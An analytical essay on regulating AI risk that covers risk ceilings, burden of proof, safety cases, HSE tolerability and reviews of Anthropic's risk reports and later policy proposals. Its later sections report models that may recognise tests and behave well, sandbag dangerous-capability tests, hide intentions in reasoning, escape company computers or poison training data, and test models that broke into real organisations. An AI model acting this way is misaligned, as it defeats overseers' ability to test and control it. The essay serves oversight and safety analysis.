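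The objection therefore defeats a rule that counts only the ruin a new technology might cause, but anyone who cites existing dangers still has to show that AI would reduce them. Nobody can observe the frequency of human extinction, so better measurement can help only indirectly, through the study of near misses, weak defences and the steps a disaster would require.

#### Calling everything ruinous

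The other objection is that someone could describe any small risk as a chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues try to prevent this by asking whether the harm could spread. A person who crosses the road carelessly may die, but doesn't cause everyone else to die. The Loch Ness monster, if it existed, could eat people only in Loch Ness. As for the idea that scratching one's nose might set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, nature has been through trillions of small disturbances and survived. (That last reply is weaker than it looks, since nobody would be left to record the opposite result.)

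The test excludes many trivial cases and distinguishes usefully between AI systems. A faulty model in one factory can do only local harm, while a fault in a model that runs a country's banks and hospitals could spread. But the test covers too much, because air travel, the internet and world trade also connect distant places and could help a disaster spread. Taleb and colleagues hold that analysts can recognize a systemic risk from a system's connections without knowing the details of the harm. On that basis they favoured severe limits on genetically modified crops, whose harm they thought could be global, while allowing nuclear power on a small scale.

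They also warn that past survival doesn't prove safety, which is statistically correct. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 years without a disaster rules out only a yearly chance of disaster above roughly 10%. But if no record of safe use could count for much and critics don't have to describe a detailed mechanism, it is hard to see what evidence could clear a suspected technology. Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic is a sensible addition. An advocate of restricting an AI system would then have to explain how its failure would spread, why people couldn't stop it, and how the damage would become permanent. Better evidence about those steps could rule out some supposed threats of ruin, even if it couldn't supply a reliable probability for the rest.

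### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Taleb and colleagues picture ruin as a barrier that a civilization hits. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that a civilization can reach it gradually as well as suddenly. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, until together they pass a critical threshold, even if no single incident looks like a threat to civilization.

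This is a hypothesis about causes. Small harms don't always accumulate, because societies also repair damage. Suppose AI incidents add five units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and people repair 10% of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 units (5 divided by 0.1). If they repair only 4% a year instead, the damage rises towards 125 units and passes a breaking point of 100 after about 40 years. Because incidents add the same harm each year in both cases, comparing this year's incidents with last year's would reveal no problem in either. A baseline that drifts upwards would make the trend even harder to see.

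The two kinds of catastrophe can also combine. As years pass without trouble, the central team that corrects 50 prescription errors a day might shrink to 20 people and then to five, so a shared failure that the pharmacies could once have survived may become a disaster. Regulators could measure some of this decline with unannounced drills every year in which hospitals or banks work for a day without the model. Drills won't show how large a failure these institutions can survive, and there is no agreed way to measure damage to trust in courts or elections, let alone how quickly that trust recovers.

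## Unknown failures and the burden of proof

Tests of a new system can reveal only the failures that somebody has thought to test for. An established practice also has a record, which includes failures nobody expected. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, seemed harmless because its makers could not find a lethal dose in animal tests. Doctors then gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children.

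A record isn't always fair evidence, though. It may not exist, since few pharmacies count the errors their checkers let through. A thorough record can make the old practice look worse than the new one, because critics can count every death caused by human drivers but can only speculate about the harm a new system might do. An AI model's record also loses some of its relevance whenever its developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

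### What ten thousand clean tests show

After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from the same equation as the mileage for driverless cars, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, it could fail up to 300,000 times a day.

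This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But to show that the system fails less than once a day, testers would need three billion tests without a failure. Users would get through that many in three days, so actual use produces evidence much faster than testing does, provided that people notice the failures. They notice when a chatbot crashes, but a patient who gets wrong advice that sounds plausible may never find out.

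The rule also depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only in a situation that occurs in one in a million real conversations and in none of the tests. At a billion conversations a day, it would misbehave a thousand times a day, and running more of the same tests would not reveal it.

### When the estimate itself is wrong

Nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe, so analysts have to derive its probability from an argument. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the argument may be flawed, and that the chance of a flaw can matter more than the figure the argument produces. The total probability has two parts:

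P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. Then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the developer's figure. If the developer refined the calculation and got 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change, and only checking the argument itself could lower it.

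Scientific arguments do sometimes fail because an assumption is wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. More careful arithmetic would not have corrected this error. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

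The result depends heavily on how dangerous the activity would be if the argument failed. If the risk would then be only 1 in a million, the total in the example is 2 in a billion, and the developer's estimate was nearly right. A critic therefore needs some reason for choosing 1 in 100. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with higher energies for billions of years. That record gave them reason to think the planet would probably be safe even if one of their theoretical arguments was mistaken, but no comparable natural record exists for advanced AI.

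A second argument can greatly reduce the risk. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the risk in the example falls to about 1 in 100 million. But if one flaw in ten comes from an assumption that both arguments share, the risk falls only to about 1 in a million.

### Making developers prove safety

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers of high-risk AI to show a regulator that they keep each kind of risk below a set limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens security or democracy, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society hasn't prepared for. A regulator would also have to specify whether a limit applies to each model, each company or each year.

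Developers would draw on evidence about a model's outputs, its internal workings and its training, and about their own security and emergency plans. One proposed test uses two models that give identical answers, but one follows instructions and the other follows them only when it infers that someone is paying attention. A developer would have to tell them apart from their internal workings alone. Such evidence would be valuable because no test of outputs could provide it, but in 2024 research on models' internal workings was not yet good enough to add much to an argument for safety.

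A developer would present the evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument it could contain: the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it wouldn't try even though it could, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops being available as systems grow more capable. The other arguments are more likely to have hidden flaws. If a safety case had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe was 1 in 100 when it was, that alone would account for the whole allowance of 1 in 100,000.

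*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI companies ignore this problem. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, but the views are their own. They reviewed five company frameworks from 2023 to early 2025, some of which have since changed, and found that the companies listed and planned for foreseeable dangers but never estimated the total risk. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had not left out any substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't understand persuasion well enough.

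Collman and colleagues also object that companies treat test results as the limit of what a model can do, when further training or better prompting might bring out more. They want companies to publish a probability for every source of risk, including dangers that nobody has thought of. A company could roughly estimate the probability of these unknown dangers from past surprises. The petroleum industry already distinguishes documented risks from those that an incident reveals. If three of a company's last ten serious incidents weren't on its list of known risks, unlisted failures probably make up a good part of its total risk. This method works only for failures common enough to have happened already, so it is of little use for estimating the risk of extinction.

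### Proof that never ends

Opponents of this burden argue that nobody can list every failure, and that a duty to try produces paperwork instead of safety. Safety cases have failed in this way. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that engineers preparing the aircraft's safety case only a few years earlier had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

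Critics of precautionary standards also object that however many worries a developer answers, someone can raise another. This is a good objection to the strictest precautionary rules. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) cites a 2002 version of the precautionary principle that bars an activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur". That requires 100% certainty, which is slightly more than American criminal courts require to send someone to prison.

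The opposite rule puts the burden on objectors. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argue that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back its concrete benefits. On this view, people may experiment with a technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. But outsiders can't easily make that case, because the company has the model, the training records and the logs. They may fail for lack of access even if the system is unsafe.

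The developer should therefore bear most of the burden of proof, but the regulator has to limit it. It can do this by fixing the required level of confidence in advance, naming the threats the developer must address, and requiring objectors who want to add another threat to give a plausible mechanism for it. The developer can then finish its case, even though some unknown risk will remain.

### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

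Wherever the burden of proof lies, a regulator can mistakenly approve a harmful system or refuse a safe one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules adopted early may prove useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when harm comes. Regulators also have a personal reason to fear wrong approvals more than wrong refusals, because the victims of an approved product can complain, while people whom a refused product would have helped usually never find out. Companies have the opposite bias because they earn money from approvals.

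Kaivanto analyses the choice with signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for telling aircraft from noise on a radar screen. The decision depends on the ratio of the two expected costs:

*R* = (chance the system is safe × cost of a wrong refusal) / (chance it is harmful × cost of a wrong approval)

If the available evidence can't distinguish safe systems from harmful ones, the regulator should refuse when *R* is below 1 and approve when it is above 1. Better evidence creates a middle range in which the regulator should wait and monitor.

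In a simplified example with invented numbers, a test raises an alarm for 90% of harmful systems and 10% of safe ones. A clean result multiplies *R* by nine, and an alarm divides it by nine. The regulator should refuse now if *R* starts below 1/9, because even a clean result would not justify approval, and approve now if *R* starts above 9, because even an alarm would not justify refusal. Between those values, the result can change the decision, so it is worth waiting for if the delay itself causes little loss.

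| System | Chance it is harmful | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a wrong refusal | *R* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-sorting app | 1% | 10 | 5 | 49.5 | Approve |
| Medical adviser | 5% | 200 | 10 | 0.95 | Wait and monitor |
| Powerful general model | 5% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.019 | Refuse |

If the test were right 99% of the time for both kinds of system, the middle range would run from 1/99 to 99. The powerful general model would then fall within that range, and a clean result would be enough to approve the model. A developer facing a ban therefore has a good reason to pay for better tests.

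Kaivanto concludes that mild versions of precaution and its rival, the innovation principle, are compatible, because both require a regulator to count the losses from both mistakes. The two principles conflict only when one side treats a loss as infinite. The model also explains why test results may not end a public dispute. People who don't trust the testers have no usable evidence, so they decide according to how large a loss they think each mistake would cause.

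Many regulators use sandboxes, which are supervised trials limited in time and scale. A sandbox limits the damage from a wrong approval, which can move a system into the range where waiting and monitoring is best. But Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are a poor fit for general-purpose models, because nobody can credibly estimate the harm from mistakes with a system that has so many uses. For the general-purpose model in the table, the regulator should approve if the harm from a wrong approval would be less than about 21, wait if it would be up to about 1,700, and refuse if it would be greater. Experts whose estimates of that harm differ by a factor of a thousand could reach all three decisions from the same test results. The decision model therefore gives the clearest guidance on products whose harms are already fairly well understood.

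### Anthropic's argument about undetected misalignment

Anthropic has tried to make a case of this kind for its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's summer 2025 models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

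The hardest part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns misalignment that nobody has detected. The company distinguishes two kinds. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so training or testing would probably reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. Anthropic breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

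risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It also considers the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds the arguments for this second claim weak because they rest mostly on the company's experience. He also notes that a model could be misaligned specifically when it is confident nobody is testing it.

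Clean test results are much less informative if a model can recognize tests and behave well during them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests catch 90% of such models and never flag a harmless one. A clean result lowers the chance to 0.2%. But if dangerous models recognize the tests 80% of the time and then behave well, the tests catch only 18% of them, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1.6%. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than its researchers can detect, and that a model might deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

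Several of the claims also assume that the models probably can't pursue a harmful plan covertly, and Anthropic admits that if this is false, many of its other claims fail too. Ord and his co-authors identified this problem. The chance that a shared assumption is false can easily outweigh a small risk estimate obtained by multiplying the probabilities of other unlikely events. The assumption here depends partly on being able to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Yet Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed some of this reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. It had also left some agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored.

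The company also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A low risk rating based on safeguards is less reliable when some of them are off.

thezvi objects most strongly to the claim that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient. The list contains eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping from the company's computers. He argues that ruling out eight known pathways shows little about others, because the company designed its defences with those eight in mind. He also doubts that safeguards would stop misalignment that nobody had detected. This second objection goes a little too far, since a barrier between a model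 and the internet can work whether or not anyone suspects the model. But someone has to set up the barrier correctly.

### What METR could check

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's case under very different conditions. In one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on what Anthropic had written. Reviewers in this position can find a gap in the reasoning, but they can't discover an incident that the company has missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

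For the part on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data, so it could check for itself whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold instead of judging only the company's argument. thezvi summarizes METR's overall position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

METR's agreement has some value because METR could have disagreed, but it came late. Anthropic's assessment covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review of the research section almost four months later, on 5 November. A regulator who had to wait for such a review before each decision would repeatedly face the evidence dilemma.

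### The breaches during tests

In the summer of 2026, separately from OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into real organizations during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is normal in such tests.

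Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have had about an 80% chance of containing no incident, though this estimate is rough because the runs were not independent. A developer could therefore have run 10,000 tests without seeing a problem that was already affecting real organizations.

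Rep. Casar's office published a letter asking whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. The first scan had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while preparing material for METR. Having to show evidence to outsiders can therefore uncover problems before the outsiders read it.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like. It can't prove there was no fifth, and demanding that proof would be unreasonable. A regulator could instead ask it to plant fake incidents in the transcripts and measure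 how many the search finds.

The breaches don't show that a catastrophe is likely, and they don't by themselves refute Anthropic's list of eight pathways, which covers only catastrophes. But they expose a weakness in how the company drew up the list. Its definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes, although a model that mistakes a live system for a simulation can do real damage. According to a critic whom thezvi quotes, Anthropic first told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from that statement. The damage to the organizations that the models broke into was the same whichever explanation is correct.

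The failures also came from a combination of a partner's error, safeguards that were off and a capable model, none of which would have caused them alone. A list of things a model might do wrong can easily miss such combinations. Developers therefore need some protections that don't depend on predicting the exact failure, such as test computers with no physical connection to the internet.

Anthropic has since strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. This makes testing safer but leaves the company with less evidence about how its models behave online, where many customers use them.

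## Combining a risk ceiling with a comparison

A company can show that its model is no worse than a rival's even if both are too dangerous, but if it has to prove that nothing can go wrong, it may never succeed. British regulators have for decades used a scheme that puts a ceiling on total risk and, below the ceiling, weighs the cost of each further precaution against its benefit.

### The British tolerability scheme

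The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, first wrote the scheme down for nuclear power stations and later applied it more widely. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, gives these guideline figures for one person's risk of death:

| Yearly risk of death | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
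| Between those figures and 1 in a million | Tolerable | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and review it periodically |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Keep the usual controls; normally nothing more |

The ceiling is based on fairness: everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so nobody should face more risk than the limit, however much other people gain. Weighing costs in the middle region is meant to promote efficiency. HSE wanted both because a ceiling alone can push regulators towards planning for unrealistic worst cases, while weighing costs alone would let a large enough benefit justify any risk. HSE also considered requiring the best available technology everywhere, but that would require furniture workshops to be as clean as drug factories.

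The duty in the middle region comes from British law, and the Court of Appeal defined it in 1949 in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and may leave out a precaution only after showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

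There is no fixed ratio for the cases in between. HSE guidance mentions rules of thumb under which a company should pay up to three times the benefit of a safety measure for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death, and a new valve would halve that. Over 20 years the valve would prevent half a death on average. At £1.65 million per death prevented, the British figure for 2008, that is worth £825,000. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the owner would buy the valve only if it cost less than this. With a factor of ten, which seems right for a risk at half the ceiling, the owner would have to buy it at any price up to about £8 million. HSE's now-withdrawn guide for chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, says that the factor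 should rise as the risk approaches the ceiling, but that it is unclear how fast.

This weighing compares the same plant with and without a precaution, so an owner can't justify omitting one by showing that the plant is as safe as its neighbour. Other companies matter only through recognised good practice, which an owner can depart from only by showing that the alternative is at least as effective. HSE decides what counts as good practice after talking to employers, unions and others, so nobody can lower the standard by pointing to a careless rival. The clauses about competitors in AI companies' policies lack this protection.

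In practice, the ceiling seldom determines whether a risk is accepted. In 1999–2000, even British construction workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000, far below their limit of 1 in 1,000. Regulators sometimes acted even when the average risk was low. Gas killed fewer than one person in a million each year, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. British law also bans a few substances outright because exposure to them is so hard to control reliably. The carcinogen 2-naphthylamine, for example, has been banned since 1967. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain about how industry uses the numbers, and HSE itself calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense.

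### Finding a number for AI

HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. If a single industrial site could have an accident that kills 50 or more people, the risk is intolerable when the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, a group of industrial installations on the Thames whose risk ministers had judged just tolerable. The withdrawn guide extends it to other sizes of accident by assuming that one ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare, so that

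deaths × yearly probability = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

Extending this line much further than HSE intended would give a maximum yearly probability of 1 in 100 million for a disaster that kills a million people, and 1 in 800 billion for human extinction. But someone could also start from HSE's limit for one member of the public, which is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 would expose each person to exactly that limit. The two extinction limits differ by a factor of 80 million, though both are based on HSE's figures. HSE warns that its criterion for large accidents may not suit even a burst dam. Anyone who wants AI to meet "the standards of other industries" therefore has to say which standard, and why it applies.

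At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues suggested a form for such thresholds that year: the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They did not specify either number and argued that regulators should set them. They prefer this form in principle mainly because it refers directly to harm, whereas a capability threshold is only a proxy for harm.

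Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cover a wider range of harms, from biological attacks to large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a safety margin for errors in the estimates. They also advise developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with a suitable base case, so their ceilings partly depend on which base case is chosen. Also in 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed common risk tiers for advanced AI, under which a company could not make its model acceptable by setting looser limits than its competitors.

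Few proposals include numbers. *Affirmative safety* includes some, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of widespread loss of control, but only as illustrations. If that is a yearly limit, it matches HSE's line for an accident that kills 1,000 people. That seems lenient for a loss of control that could kill far more.

### The judgement inside a capability threshold

The usual objection to numerical ceilings is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Raman and colleagues concede that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Companies therefore mostly use capability thresholds, which they can test. But Raman and colleagues point out that capability thresholds also imply a tolerance for risk, but less explicitly.

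Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure by five percentage points. One analyst thinks that 100 people a year would try it and that one in 50 of those who succeed would carry out an attack. Another thinks that ten people would try and that one in 500 of the successful ones would attack. For a model just below the threshold, their estimates of the added attacks per year are:

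100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1

10 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.001

That is one attack every ten years or one every thousand years. If the ceiling were one attack in a hundred years, the analysts couldn't agree on whether the model exceeded it, so the objection is correct. But when the company chose five points, it accepted one of these risks, or something in between, without knowing which.

The calculation is still useful because it shows what caution would require. If the first analyst is right, the company would have to lower its threshold to half a percentage point to stay under the ceiling, and no realistic trial could detect a rise that small. A cautious company would therefore add safeguards before measuring any rise. The dispute would then shift to questions that people can investigate, such as how many people attempt these procedures.

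### What current rules and proposals combine

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 on the evidence a developer should have before continuing training. Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes principles for American law.

| Rule or proposal | Ceiling on risk | Comparison | Who judges |
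|---|---|---|---|
| British tolerability scheme | Yes, with figures | Cost of each precaution against its benefit | HSE, with the burden of proof on the owner |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but each company draws its own | With a safe reference model, for lighter duties | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | No stated level | None | OpenAI's own safety review |
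| Amodei's principles | "Unacceptable" risk, with no figure | None | A public authority |

Under the EU Code, a developer defines tiers for each systemic risk under the AI Act, based mainly on what a model can do. The developer decides in advance which tiers are acceptable, allows a safety margin, and doesn't go ahead if a model exceeds them. Regulators can question the result, but the Code doesn't set a numerical limit.

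Under the Code, a developer has fewer duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It may, for example, skip the independent outside evaluation normally required. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which rules out most competitors' closed models. The reference model must have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. These conditions make gradual drift much less likely than under the companies' clauses about competitors. The weak point is the exemption for older models, because nobody had to assess them under the Code. However, a developer can't use an older model as a reference if it has reasonable grounds to think that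 model's risks are unacceptable.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The recommended measures listed in the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* include records that nobody can alter, monitoring that pauses a run before it does harm, and blocking thresholds for models that recognise when someone is testing them. The guidelines cover only this stage of training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal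 use or from internal use to customers.

These are mostly demands for good technology and procedures. They put the burden of proof on the developer, but the reviewer still has to decide when the protections are sufficient. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. That is a fair definition, but a safety case has no standard to meet until someone says what risk is unacceptable.

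#### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, and suggested a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against overly broad regulatory power. Neither proposal suggests an AI equivalent of the one-in-a-billion limit that American aviation guidance sets for the worst failures.

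In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) added that developers should slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face made him fear that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

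Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the models of that time about the dangerous ones to come. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these behaviors, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This option-value argument depends on researchers using the time well.

His November essay turns this into five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News sets out in detail. Under one, the authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use after mandatory tests if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Under another, they could block a model that reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety standards for that level. The other three would require risk assessments, access for evaluators, and a wait before a much more capable model helps build its successor.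 Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for carelessness.

Amodei also claims that Anthropic, by building carefully and getting others to copy its methods, could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. A fair comparison has to subtract that effect, which he doesn't estimate.

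#### Too weak or too strong

Representative Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He responded to the November essay by calling again for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts the audits would be effective. He writes that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another as its real policy. He finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes companies can build AI safely. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is more positive about OpenAI's guidelines. He isn't sure they would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully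 carried them out.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the opposite complaint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator would be a single point of failure, because Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could switch AI off. Le Pogam also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep others out. This second worry is weaker because the principles cover only companies at or near the frontier, but it would still apply to anyone trying to catch up with the leaders.

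His first worry is reasonable and overlaps with thezvi's. If the law lets officials block "unacceptable" risk without defining the term, a timid regulator can approve everything and an overbearing one can block whatever it dislikes. A published ceiling would make both harder, because a court or a journalist could compare the decision with the rule. Companies could lobby over the ceiling, but they already lobby over vaguer standards.

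### Five tests for a release

The preceding arguments suggest five questions that a regulator or developer could ask about any system:

- Ceiling: what total risk would be too much whatever the benefits, and does the system stay below it?
- Comparison: is it worse than the best realistic alternative, including waiting?
- Reversibility: could people withdraw the system, and could they repair the harm?
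- Independence: would failures happen separately, or all at once?
- Evidence: do the tests resemble real use, and could an outsider check them?

The risk ceiling should come first, as it does in Britain. Adding up scores for risk and evidence would be a mistake, because good evidence doesn't make an intolerable risk tolerable. Below the ceiling, the comparison is usually enough to decide whether to accept a risk, but a system that is hard to withdraw, or that could fail everywhere at once, should need a larger margin and better evidence. HSE similarly demands stricter measures when the uncertainty is greater or the harm could be irreversible.

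### A diagnostic tool that replaces a human check

A new technology can meet a risk ceiling that the existing method fails. Suppose a hospital wants AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, as in the Swedish trial. Based on the trial's count of interval cancers, the rate per 1,000 women is between about 1.2 and 1.9 with AI and between about 1.4 and 2.2 with two radiologists. If the health service had set a ceiling of 2 per 1,000 and required 95% confidence that the rate was below it, the AI method would have met the standard and the existing method would not.

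The comparison also favours the AI, as does the quality of the evidence. A hospital can switch the software off, provided it keeps enough radiologists who can work without it. The test of independence is harder to meet, because if many hospitals use the same program and a new type of scanner causes it to make errors, they will all miss more cancers at the same time. The radiologist who still reads every image provides some protection, but that would be lost if the software replaced both radiologists.

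So there is a good case for adopting such a tool with a human reader and regular checks. People can still disagree about what to do when the manufacturer updates it. A new trial on the same scale would take years, and the manufacturer would have updated the program again by then. Without a new trial, the hospital relies on evidence about a different version. A compromise in the spirit of the EU Code would be to run the new version on the trial's stored images, since the researchers know which of those women later had cancer, and to accept it if it does no worse. That would catch most simple faults, but it wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the new version's advice.

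### The release of a capable model's weights

Publishing a model's weights fails the reversibility test. Users can also remove the safeguards, so the developer has to assess the model without them. OpenAI did something like this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biological and hacking tasks. The copy was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger, and was only slightly better at biology than open models already available.

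This test combined a ceiling, the "High" level, with a comparison, and is better evidence than a list of refused requests. But a company can only try the training methods it knows about, and others will have years to find better ones. A model released on the basis of this kind of test should therefore be well below the ceiling. Failures may also not be independent, since every product built on the model may inherit the same flaw.

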